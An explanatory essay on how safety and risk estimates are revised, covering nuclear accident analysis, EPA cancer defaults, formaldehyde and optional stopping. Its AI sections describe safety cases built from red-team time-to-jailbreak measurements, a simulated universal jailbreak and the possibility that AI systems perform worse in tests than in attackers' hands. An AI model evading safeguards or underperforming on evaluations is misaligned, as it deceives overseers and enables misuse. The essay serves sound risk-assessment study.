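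Mendizábal and Pelayo note that the newer method still starts from a deliberately severe version of the accident, in which additional safety equipment fails. It then models the physics of what happens next realistically. The analyst identifies the inputs that matter most, such as the initial power and the rate of heat transfer, and gives each a probability distribution. A computer draws a random value for every input, calculates the temperature and repeats the process many times.

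### Why 59 runs are enough

Each run can take a lot of computing, so analysts want to do as few as possible. The most popular method for this is named after the statistician Samuel Wilks.

Suppose the model could run for ever and produce the whole distribution of peak temperatures. By definition, a single random run has a 95% chance of falling below the 95th percentile of that distribution. The chance that 59 independent runs all fall below it is 0.95⁵⁹, or about 0.049. So the chance that at least one run lands above it is

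1 − 0.95⁵⁹ = 0.951.

If at least one run is above the 95th percentile, the hottest run must be. The analyst can therefore use the highest temperature from 59 runs as an upper bound on the 95th percentile, with 95% confidence. With 58 runs, the confidence would be only 94.9%. If the highest of the 59 temperatures is below 2200 °F, the plant meets the criterion.

The calculation does not depend on the shape of the distribution or the number of uncertain inputs. It uses the same reasoning as the 3/n bound, but counts runs above the limit instead of failures. If none of 59 runs exceeds the limit, they support a bound of about 5% on the chance of exceeding it.

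The highest of 59 runs still tends to overstate the 95th percentile. On average it falls at about the 98th percentile, because a further run would have a 59 in 60 chance of coming out no higher. More runs can remove some of this excess, and the bound approaches the 95th percentile as the number of runs grows. Mendizábal and Pelayo give the example of 105 runs, where the second-highest value bounds the 95th percentile with 97% confidence. The 95% confidence applies only to a single planned set of runs, so an analyst who draws a new set after a failure no longer has it.

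### What the 59 runs leave out

The runs sample the uncertainty in the inputs, but they all use the same model, so if the model omits a physical process, all 59 runs omit it. Random sampling would not have corrected the yield prediction for Castle Bravo, for example, because every run would have left out the contribution from lithium-7.

Mendizábal and Pelayo separate the inputs that describe something real, such as pressure, from those that exist only because the model is imperfect. The program solves its equations by dividing the reactor into blocks and the accident into short time steps. The size of a block has no true value to be uncertain about, but it affects the result. They choose block sizes and time steps that make the result more pessimistic, then treat all the remaining uncertainty as uncertainty about real quantities. This is sensible if the analyst knows which choices are pessimistic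 and how large the model's error could be. Other methods estimate the model's error directly from experiments. This tests the model against something outside itself, but experiments may not reproduce every condition of a real accident.

The result also depends on the input distributions. If they are too narrow, 59 runs will give a precise bound on the wrong distribution. Mendizábal and Pelayo want regulators to check several points where this can happen:

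- A distribution estimated from a few measurements is itself uncertain, so the analyst should lean towards the dangerous side. When data are very scarce, a fixed pessimistic value may be better than a distribution.
- Analysts sometimes cut off the tails of a distribution for practical reasons. The part they remove on the dangerous side has to be small.
- Statistical tests usually accept a normal distribution unless the data clearly contradict it. For a safety calculation the burden should be reversed, because a normal distribution can understate a long tail.
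- Some runs crash. If a different time step does not fix them, the model has a shortcoming, and the analyst should replace those runs only if experts judge that it does not affect the model's validity.

Crashed runs deserve particular suspicion because a program may be more likely to crash on extreme inputs, which could have produced the highest temperature.

Operators can also use up the margin that refinement reveals. The International Atomic Energy Agency's (IAEA) *Safety margins of operating reactors* (2003) defines the safety margin, for practical purposes, as the gap between the regulator's limit and the calculated value. Better analysis can widen this gap without any change to the plant, and operators can then use some of it to improve performance. The IAEA mentions several cases in which more advanced computer programs could allow a plant to raise its power under the same limits.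 But a reactor running at higher power has more heat to remove after an accident, so if the refined calculation is wrong, the operator has given up real protection. The IAEA adds that reaching the 1200 °C limit would not necessarily mean that the fuel had lost a shape that water can cool, so the limit itself is somewhat pessimistic.

### An uplift model for AI misuse

AI developers have no equivalent of Appendix K and far fewer experiments to draw on. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) is the most explicit attempt to turn safeguard tests into a risk estimate. It describes a hypothetical developer whose AI assistant could help a novice cause large-scale harm, and estimates how much the safeguards reduce that risk. The estimate is based on how long it takes to get past the safeguards. Determined users can eventually do so, but the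 effort may persuade them to give up.

The developer starts by paying a red team, a group of people who attack the safeguards on purpose, to get the assistant to fulfil a set of harmful requests. This produces a curve showing how long it takes to get any given number of requests past the safeguards. The developer normally bans suspicious accounts, but bans would keep interrupting the test, so a separate team measures how long it takes to get around a ban, and the developer adds that time to the curve.

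An "uplift model" then converts the curve into risk. It needs these inputs:

- a, the number of attempts a year
- D, the expected damage from a successful attempt
- f(t), the distribution of the time t that people are willing to spend on an attempt
- p(t), the chance of success after time t, with one version for no assistant and another for an assistant without safeguards
- Q, the number of requests a novice makes per day
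- E(r), the extra time needed to get past the safeguards for r requests, which comes from the red team.

The yearly risk is

R = aD ∫ p(t) f(t) dt,

which is the number of attempts, multiplied by the damage and by the average chance of success. The developer calculates R for the safeguarded assistant and subtracts R for a world without the assistant. The difference is the uplift, the risk that the assistant adds.

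For the safeguarded assistant, the model shifts the success curve to the right:

p_safeguarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unsafeguarded(r/Q).

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a novice makes ten requests a day and, without safeguards, has a 10% chance of success after 50 days and 500 requests. If the red team's results imply that evading the safeguards for 500 requests would take another 70 days, the novice reaches the same 10% chance only after 120 days. If half of all people who start would spend 50 days on the attempt but only one in ten would spend 120, the safeguards cut the share of attempts that reach a 10% chance of success from 0.5 to 0.1.

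The printed formula for the world without the assistant uses the success curve for the unsafeguarded assistant, apparently by mistake. This would mean that a safeguarded assistant could never add risk. The intention is clear and the fix is easy, but the mistake shows how errors can get into a more detailed argument.

Clymer and colleagues also simulate what would happen if someone published a universal jailbreak, a simple method that defeats all the safeguards. With their example inputs, the risk takes three months to cross the threshold, because novices need time to use the method. A developer who can fix the safeguards or restrict access within one month would therefore stay below the threshold. But if a few requests or a few days were enough to cause the harm, the response would come too late. Clymer and colleagues leave that problem open.

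Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind the uplift model and say that some are false, although all can be made conservative. Two of them are that the number of attempts is fixed and that the assistant affects risk only by changing how long an attempt takes. If an assistant made more people willing to try, the model would leave out that effect unless the developer chose a high enough value of a. The red team measures E(r), but the other inputs come from expert judgement, in some cases informed by tests of what the assistant can do. In the example safety case, "expert assessment" is also the evidence that the assumptions and inputs are conservative. Clymer and colleagues call the uplift model a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, and warn that making it too conservative would produce false alarms.

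### Nine models of cyber risk

In December 2025, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) made a larger attempt, modelling nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. Each model estimates yearly economic damage by multiplying the number of attackers, the attacks each attempts per year, the chance that an attack succeeds and the damage if it does. The number of attackers can rise as AI improves, whereas the uplift model keeps the number of attempts fixed.

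In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) first estimated every factor for a world without useful AI, using past incidents and published statistics, and had an expert review each model. In a small test of this review, they falsified three of the 12 probabilities sent to one reviewer, along with their stated reasons, and he objected to all three.

The next step was to link each factor to what an AI system can do. The study used two benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks: Cybench, with 40 problems from hacking competitions, and BountyBench, with 40 real software vulnerabilities. It took five tasks of increasing difficulty from each. For each task, experts estimated the value a factor would take if attackers had an AI system that could solve tasks up to that difficulty. They gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and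 their confidence that the true value lay between them. They then discussed their answers in an online workshop and estimated again.

Collecting these answers from experts was slow. Murray and colleagues approached 43 experts, and the nine who accepted covered only one of the nine models, ransomware attacks on smaller businesses. That model required about 50 answers from each expert. To produce estimates at scale, the researchers had the AI model Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five invented cybersecurity experts, and had one human expert check the estimates for implausible values.

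A simulation combined the experts' answers. On each draw, it picked one expert at random, sampled a value for every factor from that expert's ranges, and calculated the damage. Using one expert per draw matters because someone who gives a high value for one factor may also give high values for others, and mixing experts would hide this pattern. The results of many draws form a distribution of yearly damage that reflects the experts' uncertainty.

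In seven of the nine models, the best AI systems of the time raised the estimated damage above the level without AI. Systems able to solve all the benchmark tasks raised it significantly further. But the comparison between human and simulated experts may matter more to anyone using the numbers. In the ransomware model, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The two groups' estimates of the total increase in risk could differ by more than a factor of ten.

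Murray and colleagues describe the simulated experts as "more conservative", meaning that they predicted less uplift, but in a safety case a lower risk estimate is less conservative. Replacing the human experts saved a great deal of work but lowered the estimate, and Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated results may systematically understate the total risk. The human estimates were imperfect too, as one expert gave a value three times lower than the figure for a world without AI, apparently by overlooking that figure.

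Several other simplifications lower the estimates. The models leave out routes to a successful attack that nobody listed. They capture uncertainty about average outcomes but not the full spread of outcomes, so they probably understate the risk when a few attacks cause most of the damage. If an AI system performs worse in tests than it could in an attacker's hands, every estimate will be too low. The assumption that attackers have full access to the system's dangerous abilities, as if it had no safeguards, raises the estimates instead.

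Nobody knows how these errors combine, so the results are not conservative bounds. There is also little data on real AI-enabled attacks to check the results against. Murray and colleagues call the results illustrative and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. They see more value in showing experts exactly where their views differ.

### What would justify cutting 0.5 to 0.1?

In the invented misuse example, the developer lowered its estimate of the share of attempts that get past the safeguards from 0.5 to 0.1, because testers succeeded about one time in ten. That result justifies the lower estimate only if the testers made enough attempts.

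A developer can have enough evidence to reject a pessimistic value long before it has enough to justify the value it wants to use instead. Five failed attempts in a row are enough to reject the figure of 0.5, because they would happen only about 3% of the time if half of all attempts succeeded. But they support an upper bound no lower than 0.45. By the 3/n rule, a bound of 0.1 takes about 30 independent, representative attempts with no successes.

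Three successes in 30 attempts give a best estimate of 0.1, but the 95% upper bound is about 0.24. Using the upper bound would raise the final estimate in the example from 0.005 to 0.012, and the AI model would fail. With 30 successes in 300 attempts, the observed success rate is the same, but the bound would be about 0.13 and the final estimate just under 0.007, so the model would pass.

More test attempts do not help if real attackers differ from the testers. Clymer and colleagues want the red team to be more competent than the novices it stands in for, to have at least the same resources, and to earn large sums for breaking the safeguards. They would also keep it working after release, because far more people then search for weaknesses and can share what they find. Suppose a universal jailbreak circulates for one month of the year and every attempt in that month succeeds, while one in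 ten succeeds in the other 11 months. The average success rate over the year is 0.175, even though the test result of 0.1 was accurate when it was measured.

The strength of evidence for a refinement can also be expressed as a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the system is safe divided by its probability if the system is unsafe. Multiplying the odds that the system is safe by this ratio gives the new odds. Suppose a developer wants to lower the probability that a system is unsafe from 3% to 0.25%, two figures that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt used in 2025. The odds of safety have to rise from about 32:1 to 399:1, so the evidence has to be between 12 and 13 times as likely if the system is safe as if it is unsafe.

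If a safe system is almost certain to pass a particular test, a pass justifies the new figure only if an unsafe system would pass no more than about 8% of the time. If an unsafe system would pass half the time, a pass lowers the probability that the system is unsafe only from 3% to about 1.5%. Passing four such tests would be enough if their errors were independent. But if an unsafe system that passes one test would pass all four, passing the other three leaves the probability at about 1.5%.

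## How much evidence it takes to drop a default assumption

A likelihood ratio measures how strong the evidence for a refinement is, but someone still has to decide how strong it needs to be. American regulators of toxic chemicals have argued about this for more than forty years. In their risk estimates, they rely on cautious default assumptions until evidence justifies replacing them. A manufacturer whose product looks dangerous under a default has a reason to challenge it.

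### The straight line at low doses

Most evidence that a chemical causes cancer comes from animals given very high doses. Laboratories can measure tumour rates between about 1% and 50%, but regulators care about risks as low as one in a million. Testing more animals helps only a little. By the 3/n rule, 3,000 tumour-free animals would show only that the risk at that dose was below about 1 in 1,000.

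The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) fills this gap by assuming a straight line at low doses, so that cutting the dose by a factor of 1,000 cuts the risk by the same factor. The main alternative is to assume a threshold, a dose below which the chemical causes no cancer. Suppose a chemical gives tumours to 10% of rats at 10 parts per million (ppm). At 0.1 ppm, the risk would be 1 in 1,000 under a straight line but zero with a threshold at 1 ppm, and no affordable experiment could show which is right.

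The EPA also assumes by default that people are at least as sensitive as the most sensitive animals tested, and it converts doses between species by body surface area. It mostly chose its defaults to make overestimates more likely than underestimates.

Fixing these choices in advance stops officials from picking whichever model gives the convenient answer. The same data can produce conflicting risk assessments, as Mayo (1988) illustrates with formaldehyde, an industrial chemical used in plywood and particle board. According to Putnam and Graham's timeline, the EPA declined to make formaldehyde a priority under administrator Anne Gorsuch, but made it one under her successor, William Ruckelshaus.

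### Who has to show what

In 1983 the National Research Council, which advises the American government on science, defined a default as the option that appears best "in the absence of data to the contrary". The EPA's 1986 cancer guidelines used similar wording, which put the burden of persuasion on anyone who wanted to replace the straight line.

Neither document settled how much contrary data it would take to drop a default. A second committee, in the National Academies' *Strategies for Improving Risk Assessment* (1994), found that the EPA had never clearly stated its criteria. In practice, the agency seemed to drop a default when knowledgeable scientists agreed that the evidence justified it, and it relied on its Science Advisory Board, a panel of outside experts, to judge whether they agreed. The committee worried that rigid criteria would make defaults inflexible and that having no criteria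 would let people subvert them at will.

The EPA had considered these four challenges, among others:

| Chemical | Argument against the default | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Unleaded petrol and several solvents | Kidney tumours in male rats depend on a protein not detectable in people | Accepted in 1991, with strict criteria for which chemicals qualify |
| Methylene chloride, a solvent | Human tissue makes less of the harmful by-product than mouse tissue does | Accepted, and the estimated risk fell by a factor of about nine |
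| Trichloroethylene, a solvent | Mouse liver tumours may come from a process to which people are much less sensitive | Refused by the advisory board as "plausible but unproven" |
| Dioxin | The chemical acts by binding to a receptor in cells, so the straight line may be wrong | The board agreed with the criticism but found no scientific basis for a new number |

Critics soon questioned both accepted departures. One researcher suggested that the rat protein might merely carry toxic substances to the kidney, in which case other proteins could do the same in people. The methylene chloride revision replaced pessimistic inputs with central ones as well as changing the model, and only the change of model had evidence behind it. Finkel cites an uncertainty analysis which found that, to keep a 95th-percentile estimate, the EPA might have had to multiply its figure by 1.5 instead of dividing it by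 nine.

Since the EPA's 2005 cancer guidelines, assessors have analysed all the relevant data first and turned to a default only where the data leave an important gap. This makes it harder to use a default out of habit, but people can still disagree about whether a gap remains. The National Research Council's *Science and Decisions* (2009) addressed that disagreement by recommending that the EPA replace a default only when the evidence for an alternative is "clearly superior". An alternative that is only as good as the default, or slightly better, would fail this test.

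### Plausible conservatism against full use of the science

The 1994 committee could not agree on a standard, so it published two opposing papers by its members. In *The Case for "Plausible Conservatism" in Choosing and Altering Defaults*, Finkel (1994) proposed that the EPA list the models that knowledgeable scientists consider plausible and adopt the most cautious of them as the default. The agency would replace that default only if persuasive evidence, reflected in a general scientific consensus, showed that the alternative was now at the cautious end of the plausible range. Roger McClellan and Warner North replied in *Making Full Use of Scientific Information in Risk Assessment*, accepting caution as a way to choose defaults but not as a test for replacing them.

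The two sides disagreed about several premises.

Finkel argues that no risk estimate is free of value judgements. Reporting the most likely value ignores how large the errors may be, reporting the mean weighs errors in both directions equally, and reporting a high percentile gives more weight to underestimates. McClellan and North reply that officials should make such judgements openly as policy, after scientists have described the evidence. Finkel answers that officials can't add a sensible safety margin unless scientists have already worked out how bad the risk could plausibly be. He is right, and this is a reason to calculate the cautious estimate, but not a reason to show officials only that one. Both sides also wanted assessors to report the uncertainty.

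Finkel compares using a conservative risk estimate to allowing extra time to catch a plane. Most travellers would rather arrive ten minutes early than ten minutes late, so they allow for a long queue even though there may not be one. McClellan and North think the traveller would rather know the possibilities, for example that the drive normally takes 30 minutes, with a 20% chance of a delay of 10 to 30 minutes. That is more useful than a single number, but the traveller still has to decide when to leave.

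The mean of a lopsided distribution can be far above its median. In Finkel's example, the standard error is a factor of ten in either direction, so the mean is 14 times the median and the 90th percentile is 19 times the median. An estimate that looks extreme may therefore be close to the average risk, which weakens the complaint that cautious assumptions compound into excessive estimates. But this argument holds only when the uncertainty is enormous. For a lognormal quantity, the mean exceeds the 95th percentile only if the 95th percentile is more than about 220 times the median.

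McClellan and North fear that if the EPA requires so much evidence to drop a default that it is unlikely to act on new studies, nobody will pay for them, and estimates will stay at the level the defaults produce. Finkel replies that researchers already put much more effort into showing that risks are lower than into showing that they are higher. An agency that starts with a high estimate can use that effort, whereas few people would try to correct an estimate that was too low. His argument seems stronger for a profitable chemical than for one with no wealthy manufacturer. He had also conceded, in *Is Risk Assessment Really Too Conservative?* (1989), that some cautious rules discourage research, since a company gains nothing by paying for another animal study if the agency always uses the one with the highest result.

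Finkel sees no reason to be less cautious when replacing a default than when choosing it. He distinguishes the level of caution, such as using the 95th percentile, from its amount, which is the distance between the cautious estimate and the central one. As knowledge improves, the amount should shrink while the level stays the same. McClellan and North object that his test is too hard for new science to pass, and that value judgements about caution would largely determine the result.

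Finkel's distinction explains what went wrong with methylene chloride, where the estimate fell partly because it was made less cautious. It works less well when scientists must choose between two theories. If the risk is zero under one and unacceptably high under the other, no percentile lies between them. Both sides thought it misleading to report only the average of the two. McClellan and North would tell the official about both possibilities and their probabilities, while Finkel would keep the higher estimate until scientists agreed on the other theory.

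### Uneven caution distorts priorities

The policy analysts Albert Nichols and Richard Zeckhauser raised a different objection, which Finkel considers one of the strongest. They called it "asymmetric conservatism". Applying the same cautious assumption everywhere can exaggerate some risks much more than others, so an agency that ranks hazards by the results may spend its money on the wrong ones.

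For example, the EPA might assume that the person most exposed to a waste site lives at its boundary, directly downwind. At one site the nearest house may be hundreds of metres away in another direction, while at another someone does live there. Suppose the estimated cancer risks are 1 in 10,000 at the first site and 1 in 100,000 at the second. If the first estimate is 20 times too high and the second is accurate, the second site is twice as dangerous, but the agency would clean up the first.

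Finkel offers two replies. First, best estimates also misrank uncertain risks. Two risks can rank one way by their medians and the opposite way by their upper bounds, so no single ranking is correct. Second, the agency can keep the level of caution roughly constant across assessments and also calculate central estimates for use only in ranking. This would correct much of the distortion without lowering the estimates that set safety limits, but it requires an uncertainty analysis for every hazard, which is expensive.

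Dropping defaults one at a time can make the problem worse. The male-rat kidney research happened because several of the chemicals were economically important. A chemical with a prosperous manufacturer is more likely to get the studies that lower its risk estimate, while an equally harmless chemical without one keeps its default.

### Formaldehyde

In the main rat experiment, many animals developed nasal tumours at 14.3 ppm of formaldehyde in the air. A straight line from that result predicts 37 tumours at 5.6 ppm and 15 at 2 ppm, but the researchers found two at 5.6 ppm and none at 2 ppm. This suggested that the risk might fall off faster than the EPA's default model implied. It did not refute the model, which can curve at high doses and becomes straight only at low ones.

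The default also took the concentration in the air as the measure of dose. To find out how much formaldehyde reaches the tissue, researchers measured how often it binds DNA to proteins there. These "cross-links" fell off steeply at lower concentrations, and monkeys, whose breathing resembles that of people, had far fewer than rats at the same exposure. The EPA's upper estimate of the lifetime cancer risk from continuous exposure to 1 ppm changed as follows:

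| Basis of the estimate | Upper estimate of lifetime risk at 1 ppm |
|---|---|
| Concentration in the air | 0.016 |
| Cross-links in rats | 0.0028 |
| Cross-links in monkeys | 0.00033 |

The last figure is almost 50 times lower than the first. McClellan and North describe this as a large reduction in uncertainty, because the true risk could be zero in all three rows and the top of the range had fallen. But the range is narrower only if the new measure of dose is right, and the EPA noted that nobody knew whether the cross-links helped cause the cancer. In 1992 its Science Advisory Board asked for another estimate based on human data, and for a report showing all the estimates with their uncertainties.

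Rory Conolly and colleagues at a research institute supported by the chemical industry then built a much more detailed model, published in 2003 and 2004. They simulated the flow of air through the nose to find where formaldehyde is absorbed. From this they calculated the number of cross-links and the amount of cell death, which makes the surviving cells divide faster to repair the tissue. Finally, they calculated how mutations and cell division turn normal cells into tumours. For people, they estimated a cancer risk of one in a million or less at relevant exposures. By comparison, the default estimate of 0.016 at 1 ppm gives about 1 in 600 at 0.1 ppm.

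In 2008 Kenny Crump and colleagues tested how much this result depended on the model's uncertain inputs. They changed two of them:

- The modellers had compared the exposed rats with unexposed rats from many earlier studies. Using only the unexposed rats from inhalation studies raised the estimated human risk by a factor of 50. Using only those from the formaldehyde experiments themselves removed any upper limit on the risk.
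- The modellers had no data on how formaldehyde affects the division and death of cells that have already begun to turn cancerous. Crump and colleagues made small changes to the assumed rates that fitted the available data equally well. The resulting estimates ran from below zero, meaning that formaldehyde would prevent cancer, to 10,000 times the figure the modellers had called conservative.

If the conservative figure were one in a million, the top of that range would be one in 100. The modellers replied that the altered inputs were biologically unrealistic. In 2011, a National Research Council committee partly agreed, considering some of the changes extreme. It advised the EPA to use the model alongside its other methods and compare the results.

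Crump and colleagues did not show that the risk is high. The factor of 10,000 isn't a best estimate, because an input can fit the rat data and still be unlikely on other grounds. But the modellers' low figure depended on an assumption they had no data for. More detailed biology had moved the uncertainty to a less visible part of the model, and a cautious estimate would have to cover it.

The EPA's new assessment, completed in August 2024, based its cancer estimate on industrial workers exposed to formaldehyde and kept the straight-line assumption at low doses. With an adjustment for greater sensitivity in childhood, the estimated lifetime risk was about 0.013 at 1 ppm, close to the original 0.016. Both estimates assume a straight line, so their agreement doesn't prove that the line is straight. In December 2025 the EPA proposed to stop using the straight-line cancer estimate when it regulates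 formaldehyde in commerce, arguing that a limit low enough to prevent irritation would also protect people from cancer. Conolly and colleagues had drawn much the same conclusion in 2004.

### Standards of proof and the two errors

An agency deciding whether to drop a default can err by keeping a needless restriction, which wastes money and may deprive people of a useful product, or by dropping a needed one, which lets people come to harm. Requiring stronger evidence to drop the default makes the second mistake rarer and the first more common.

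The right balance depends on the cost of each. The National Academies' *Dealing with Uncertainty About Risk in Risk Management* describes an argument that Talbot Page made in 1978 for weighing the two costs by their probabilities. Let p be the probability that the restriction is needed, D the cost of dropping it if it is needed, and K the cost of keeping it if it isn't. Dropping the restriction has an expected cost of pD, and keeping it has an expected cost of (1 − p)K. The agency should therefore drop it only if

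p < K / (K + D).

| Cost of dropping a needed restriction, compared with keeping a needless one | Confidence needed that the restriction is needless |
|---|---|
| Equal | 50% |
| 3 times as high | 75% |
| 9 times as high | 90% |
| 19 times as high | 95% |
| 99 times as high | 99% |

If the alternative only has to be more plausible than the default, the required confidence is just over 50%, which makes sense only if the two mistakes are about equally bad. Proof beyond reasonable doubt would be near the bottom of the table. Finkel rejected that standard because a single dissenting scientist could block any change, and placed his "persuasive evidence" between these two standards. "Clearly superior" also falls between them, but there is no agreed number for it.

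Suppose the evidence on each of 100 chemicals gives 80% confidence that its restriction is needless. If the alternative only has to be more plausible than the default, the agency drops all 100 restrictions, and about 20 of those decisions are wrong. If the agency requires 95% confidence, it drops none, and about 80 needless restrictions remain. If the two kinds of mistake are equally harmful, the lenient standard does less harm. But if dropping a needed restriction is nine times as harmful as keeping a needless one, the 20 mistakes do as much harm as 180 needless restrictions, so the strict standard is better.

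Page thought that environmental risks often combine modest benefits with catastrophic harm, which would justify restricting a substance whenever there is reasonable doubt about its safety. This reasoning fits a food colouring that nobody needs better than it fits formaldehyde, because many products depend on formaldehyde and restricting it needlessly would be more damaging.

The probability p in this calculation also has to include doubt about the argument. Someone who trusts the industry model completely would put p near zero and drop the restriction under any standard in the table. Someone who thinks there is a 20% chance that the model badly understates the risk would drop the restriction under the lenient standard but keep it under the 95% standard. So the model could be more plausible than the default without being clearly superior, and the EPA's decision would depend on which standard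 it had adopted.

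## What happens when revision stops at the first acceptable number

A standard such as "clearly superior" applies to one revision at a time. Even if every revision in a series meets the standard, the final figure can still be too low, because it also depends on which assumptions the developer reopens and when they stop.

### Stopping at the first pass

Suppose a system's true risk is three times the acceptance threshold, so the system should fail. The developer estimates the risk honestly but imprecisely. The base-10 logarithm of each estimate is normally distributed around the logarithm of the true risk, with a standard deviation of 0.5, so about two thirds of the estimates are within a factor of 3.2 of the true risk.

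An estimate passes only if it is more than three times too low. The logarithm of 3 is 0.477, or 0.954 standard deviations, so the chance of a pass is Φ(−0.954), or about 17%. Now suppose the developer makes a new, independent estimate after each failure and stops at the first pass, with a limit of five estimates. The system fails only if all five estimates fail, so its chance of passing is

1 − 0.83⁵ = 0.61.

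The unsafe system passes 61% of the time, even though each estimate is unbiased. If the developer instead always made all five estimates and averaged their logarithms, the standard deviation of the average would be 0.5/√5, or about 0.22, and the system would pass only 1.6% of the time.

Successive estimates of one system are rarely independent, because a developer who refines one factor usually keeps the others. This table gives the chance that the same unsafe system passes when the errors in the five estimates are correlated.

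| Correlation between errors | Stopping at the first pass | Averaging all five |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 61% | 1.6% |
| 0.5 | 43% | 11% |
| 0.9 | 27% | 16% |
| 1 | 17% | 17% |

Correlation between the estimates' errors makes early stopping less harmful, because an estimate that repeats most of the previous error has little new chance of being acceptable by luck. But it also makes averaging less useful, because if all five estimates share the same error, their average is no more accurate than any one of them.

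The calculation also assumes that later estimates are no better than earlier ones, but refinement is supposed to improve them. Suppose the standard deviation falls from 0.5 to 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 over five independent estimates. Stopping at the first pass then clears the unsafe system 31% of the time. Nearly all of those passes come from the first three estimates, and the fifth on its own would almost never pass the system by mistake. So a developer who can make a much better estimate should make it even if a cruder one has already passed.

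### What the earlier failures mean

Statisticians call this problem optional stopping, which means using the results so far to decide whether to collect more data. How much it matters depends on what the developer does with the earlier results.

A safe system whose true risk is a third of the threshold passes on a single estimate 83% of the time, while the unsafe system passes 17% of the time, so a pass is 4.9 times as likely if the system is safe. If a reviewer knows only that the system passed within five attempts, this likelihood ratio drops to about 1.6, because the safe system almost always passes and the unsafe one passes 61% of the time.

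If the reviewer learns that the system failed four times before it passed, the evidence instead suggests that the system is unsafe. Each failure is 4.9 times as likely if the system is unsafe, and the pass cancels out one of the four, so the whole record is 4.9³, or more than 100, times as likely if the system is unsafe. The final report might contain the same passing figure with or without the earlier failures.

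If the developer instead keeps a running average of all the estimates and stops as soon as the average passes, the unsafe system passes about 22% of the time instead of 61%. Many Bayesian statisticians would say that this average needs no further penalty for the stopping rule, since the failed estimates are already part of the evidence. But a regulator who will apply the same procedure to many systems has reason to care how often unsafe ones pass. With a fixed set of five estimates, this one would pass 1.6% of the time.

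### Correcting only the factors that are too high

We have assumed so far that each new estimate is as likely to be too high as too low. A developer who chooses which assumptions to re-examine can lower the figure much more reliably than random errors would.

Suppose a risk estimate multiplies ten factors. Five are three times too high and five are three times too low, so the errors cancel and the product is right. The developer then corrects the high factors one at a time. The product is three times too low after one correction, nine times too low after two, and 243 (3⁵) times too low after all five. Each correction replaces a wrong value with the right one, so a reviewer who checks only the corrections will find nothing wrong.

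Even if the developer also corrects two of the low factors, so that the selection is only partial, the product is still 27 times too low.

The Safety Case Forum's view that errors on the low side are rarer makes the example less alarming. Suppose eight factors are each three times too high and two are each three times too low. The first estimate is then 729 times too high. But if the developer corrects only the eight high factors, the two low errors remain and the result is nine times too low. A system with a true risk of up to nine times the threshold could then pass, because the corrections have removed the large margin in the first estimate.

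The same thing could happen in the invented misuse example, where the developer refined two factors and left the number of attempts at two a year. With six attempts a year, the passing estimate of 0.005 becomes 0.015, above the threshold of 0.01. For the AI model to pass again, the developer would have to show that the police, equipment failures and other obstacles stop more than two thirds of the remaining attempts, instead of the half assumed in the first estimate.

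A developer who chose at random which factors to revise would avoid this bias, because in the first version of the example the corrections would be as likely to raise the product as to lower it. But revising the factors that look most inflated is also the easiest way to remove real pessimism, so a developer can introduce the bias without any bad motive.

### Repeating the 59-run test

Formal statistical methods can have the same problem. Under Wilks's method, a reactor passes if 59 random runs of the accident model all stay below the temperature limit. If more than 5% of possible runs would exceed the limit, the reactor has less than a 5% chance of passing.

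An analyst can also do more runs and allow some to exceed the limit. With 93 runs, the second-highest temperature has to be below the limit, so one run may exceed it. With 124 runs, the third-highest has to be below it, so two may. *WilksFormula* (Lemaitre and Iooss) documents a software function that calculates the minimum number of runs for whichever rank the analyst chooses. Each of the three tests is valid if the analyst chooses it in advance.

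Suppose instead that the analyst starts with 59 runs, adds 34 if the first test fails, and adds another 31 if the second test fails. Let the true chance of exceeding the limit be exactly 5%, so that the plant is on the edge of failing the criterion. The analyst can pass it at three points:

- **After 59 runs**, if none exceeds the limit. The probability is 0.95⁵⁹ = 0.0485.
- **After 93 runs**, if exactly one of the first 59 exceeds the limit and none of the next 34 does. The probability is 59 × 0.05 × 0.95⁹² = 0.0263.
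- **After 124 runs**, if exactly two of the first 93 exceed the limit and none of the last 31 does. The two can't both be among the 34 added runs, because the plant would then have passed after 59. This leaves 4,278 − 561 = 3,717 possible pairs, so the probability is 3,717 × 0.05² × 0.95¹²² = 0.0178.

The cumulative chance of a false pass rises from 4.8% after the first test to 7.5% after the second and 9.3% after the third. The analyst would still report 95% confidence after the third test, although the procedure no longer provides it.

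An analyst may understandably want to continue after a failed test, because the failure is often bad luck. A plant with a 2% chance of exceeding the limit meets the criterion comfortably but fails the 59-run test 70% of the time. The solution is to commit to more runs from the start. With 124 runs, this plant's chance of passing rises from 30% to 55%, while the chance of a false pass stays just below 5%.

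Extending the test also adds little to the chance of passing a plant that is clearly unsafe. If the true chance of exceeding the limit is 10%, the three stages together pass the plant 0.25% of the time, compared with 0.20% for the first stage alone.

Discarding a failed set of runs and starting over is worse than adding runs to it. If the analyst draws new sets of 59, 93 and 124 runs, the chance of a false pass at the 5% boundary is about 14%. A computer generates its random inputs from a starting number called a seed, so the analyst can get a new set by changing the seed. An analyst who tried ten seeds with 59 runs each would have a 39% chance of at least one false pass, and a report of only the successful set would look the same as a report of a valid test.

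Mendizábal and Pelayo advise regulators to pay attention to an operator's "reseeding policy". Operators sometimes have good reasons to repeat an analysis, such as a change to the plant or an error in the method, and they can then keep the old seed or use a new one. The two choices support different statistical conclusions.

### The optimizer's curse

Smith and Winkler (2006) describe a closely related bias in decision theory in *The optimizer's curse*. People who choose the option with the highest estimated value should expect to be disappointed, even if every estimate is unbiased, because an option is more likely to be ranked first if its estimate happens to be too high.

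In Smith and Winkler's simplest example, three options all have a true value of zero, and each estimate has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the expected disappointment is 0.85. It is smaller when the options' true values differ, because the best option then has the highest estimate more often. But it shrinks more slowly than Smith and Winkler first reported. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) acknowledges an error in their simulation that Tim Nieman, a consultant, had pointed out. With true values one standard deviation apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54, not 0.22 as first reported.

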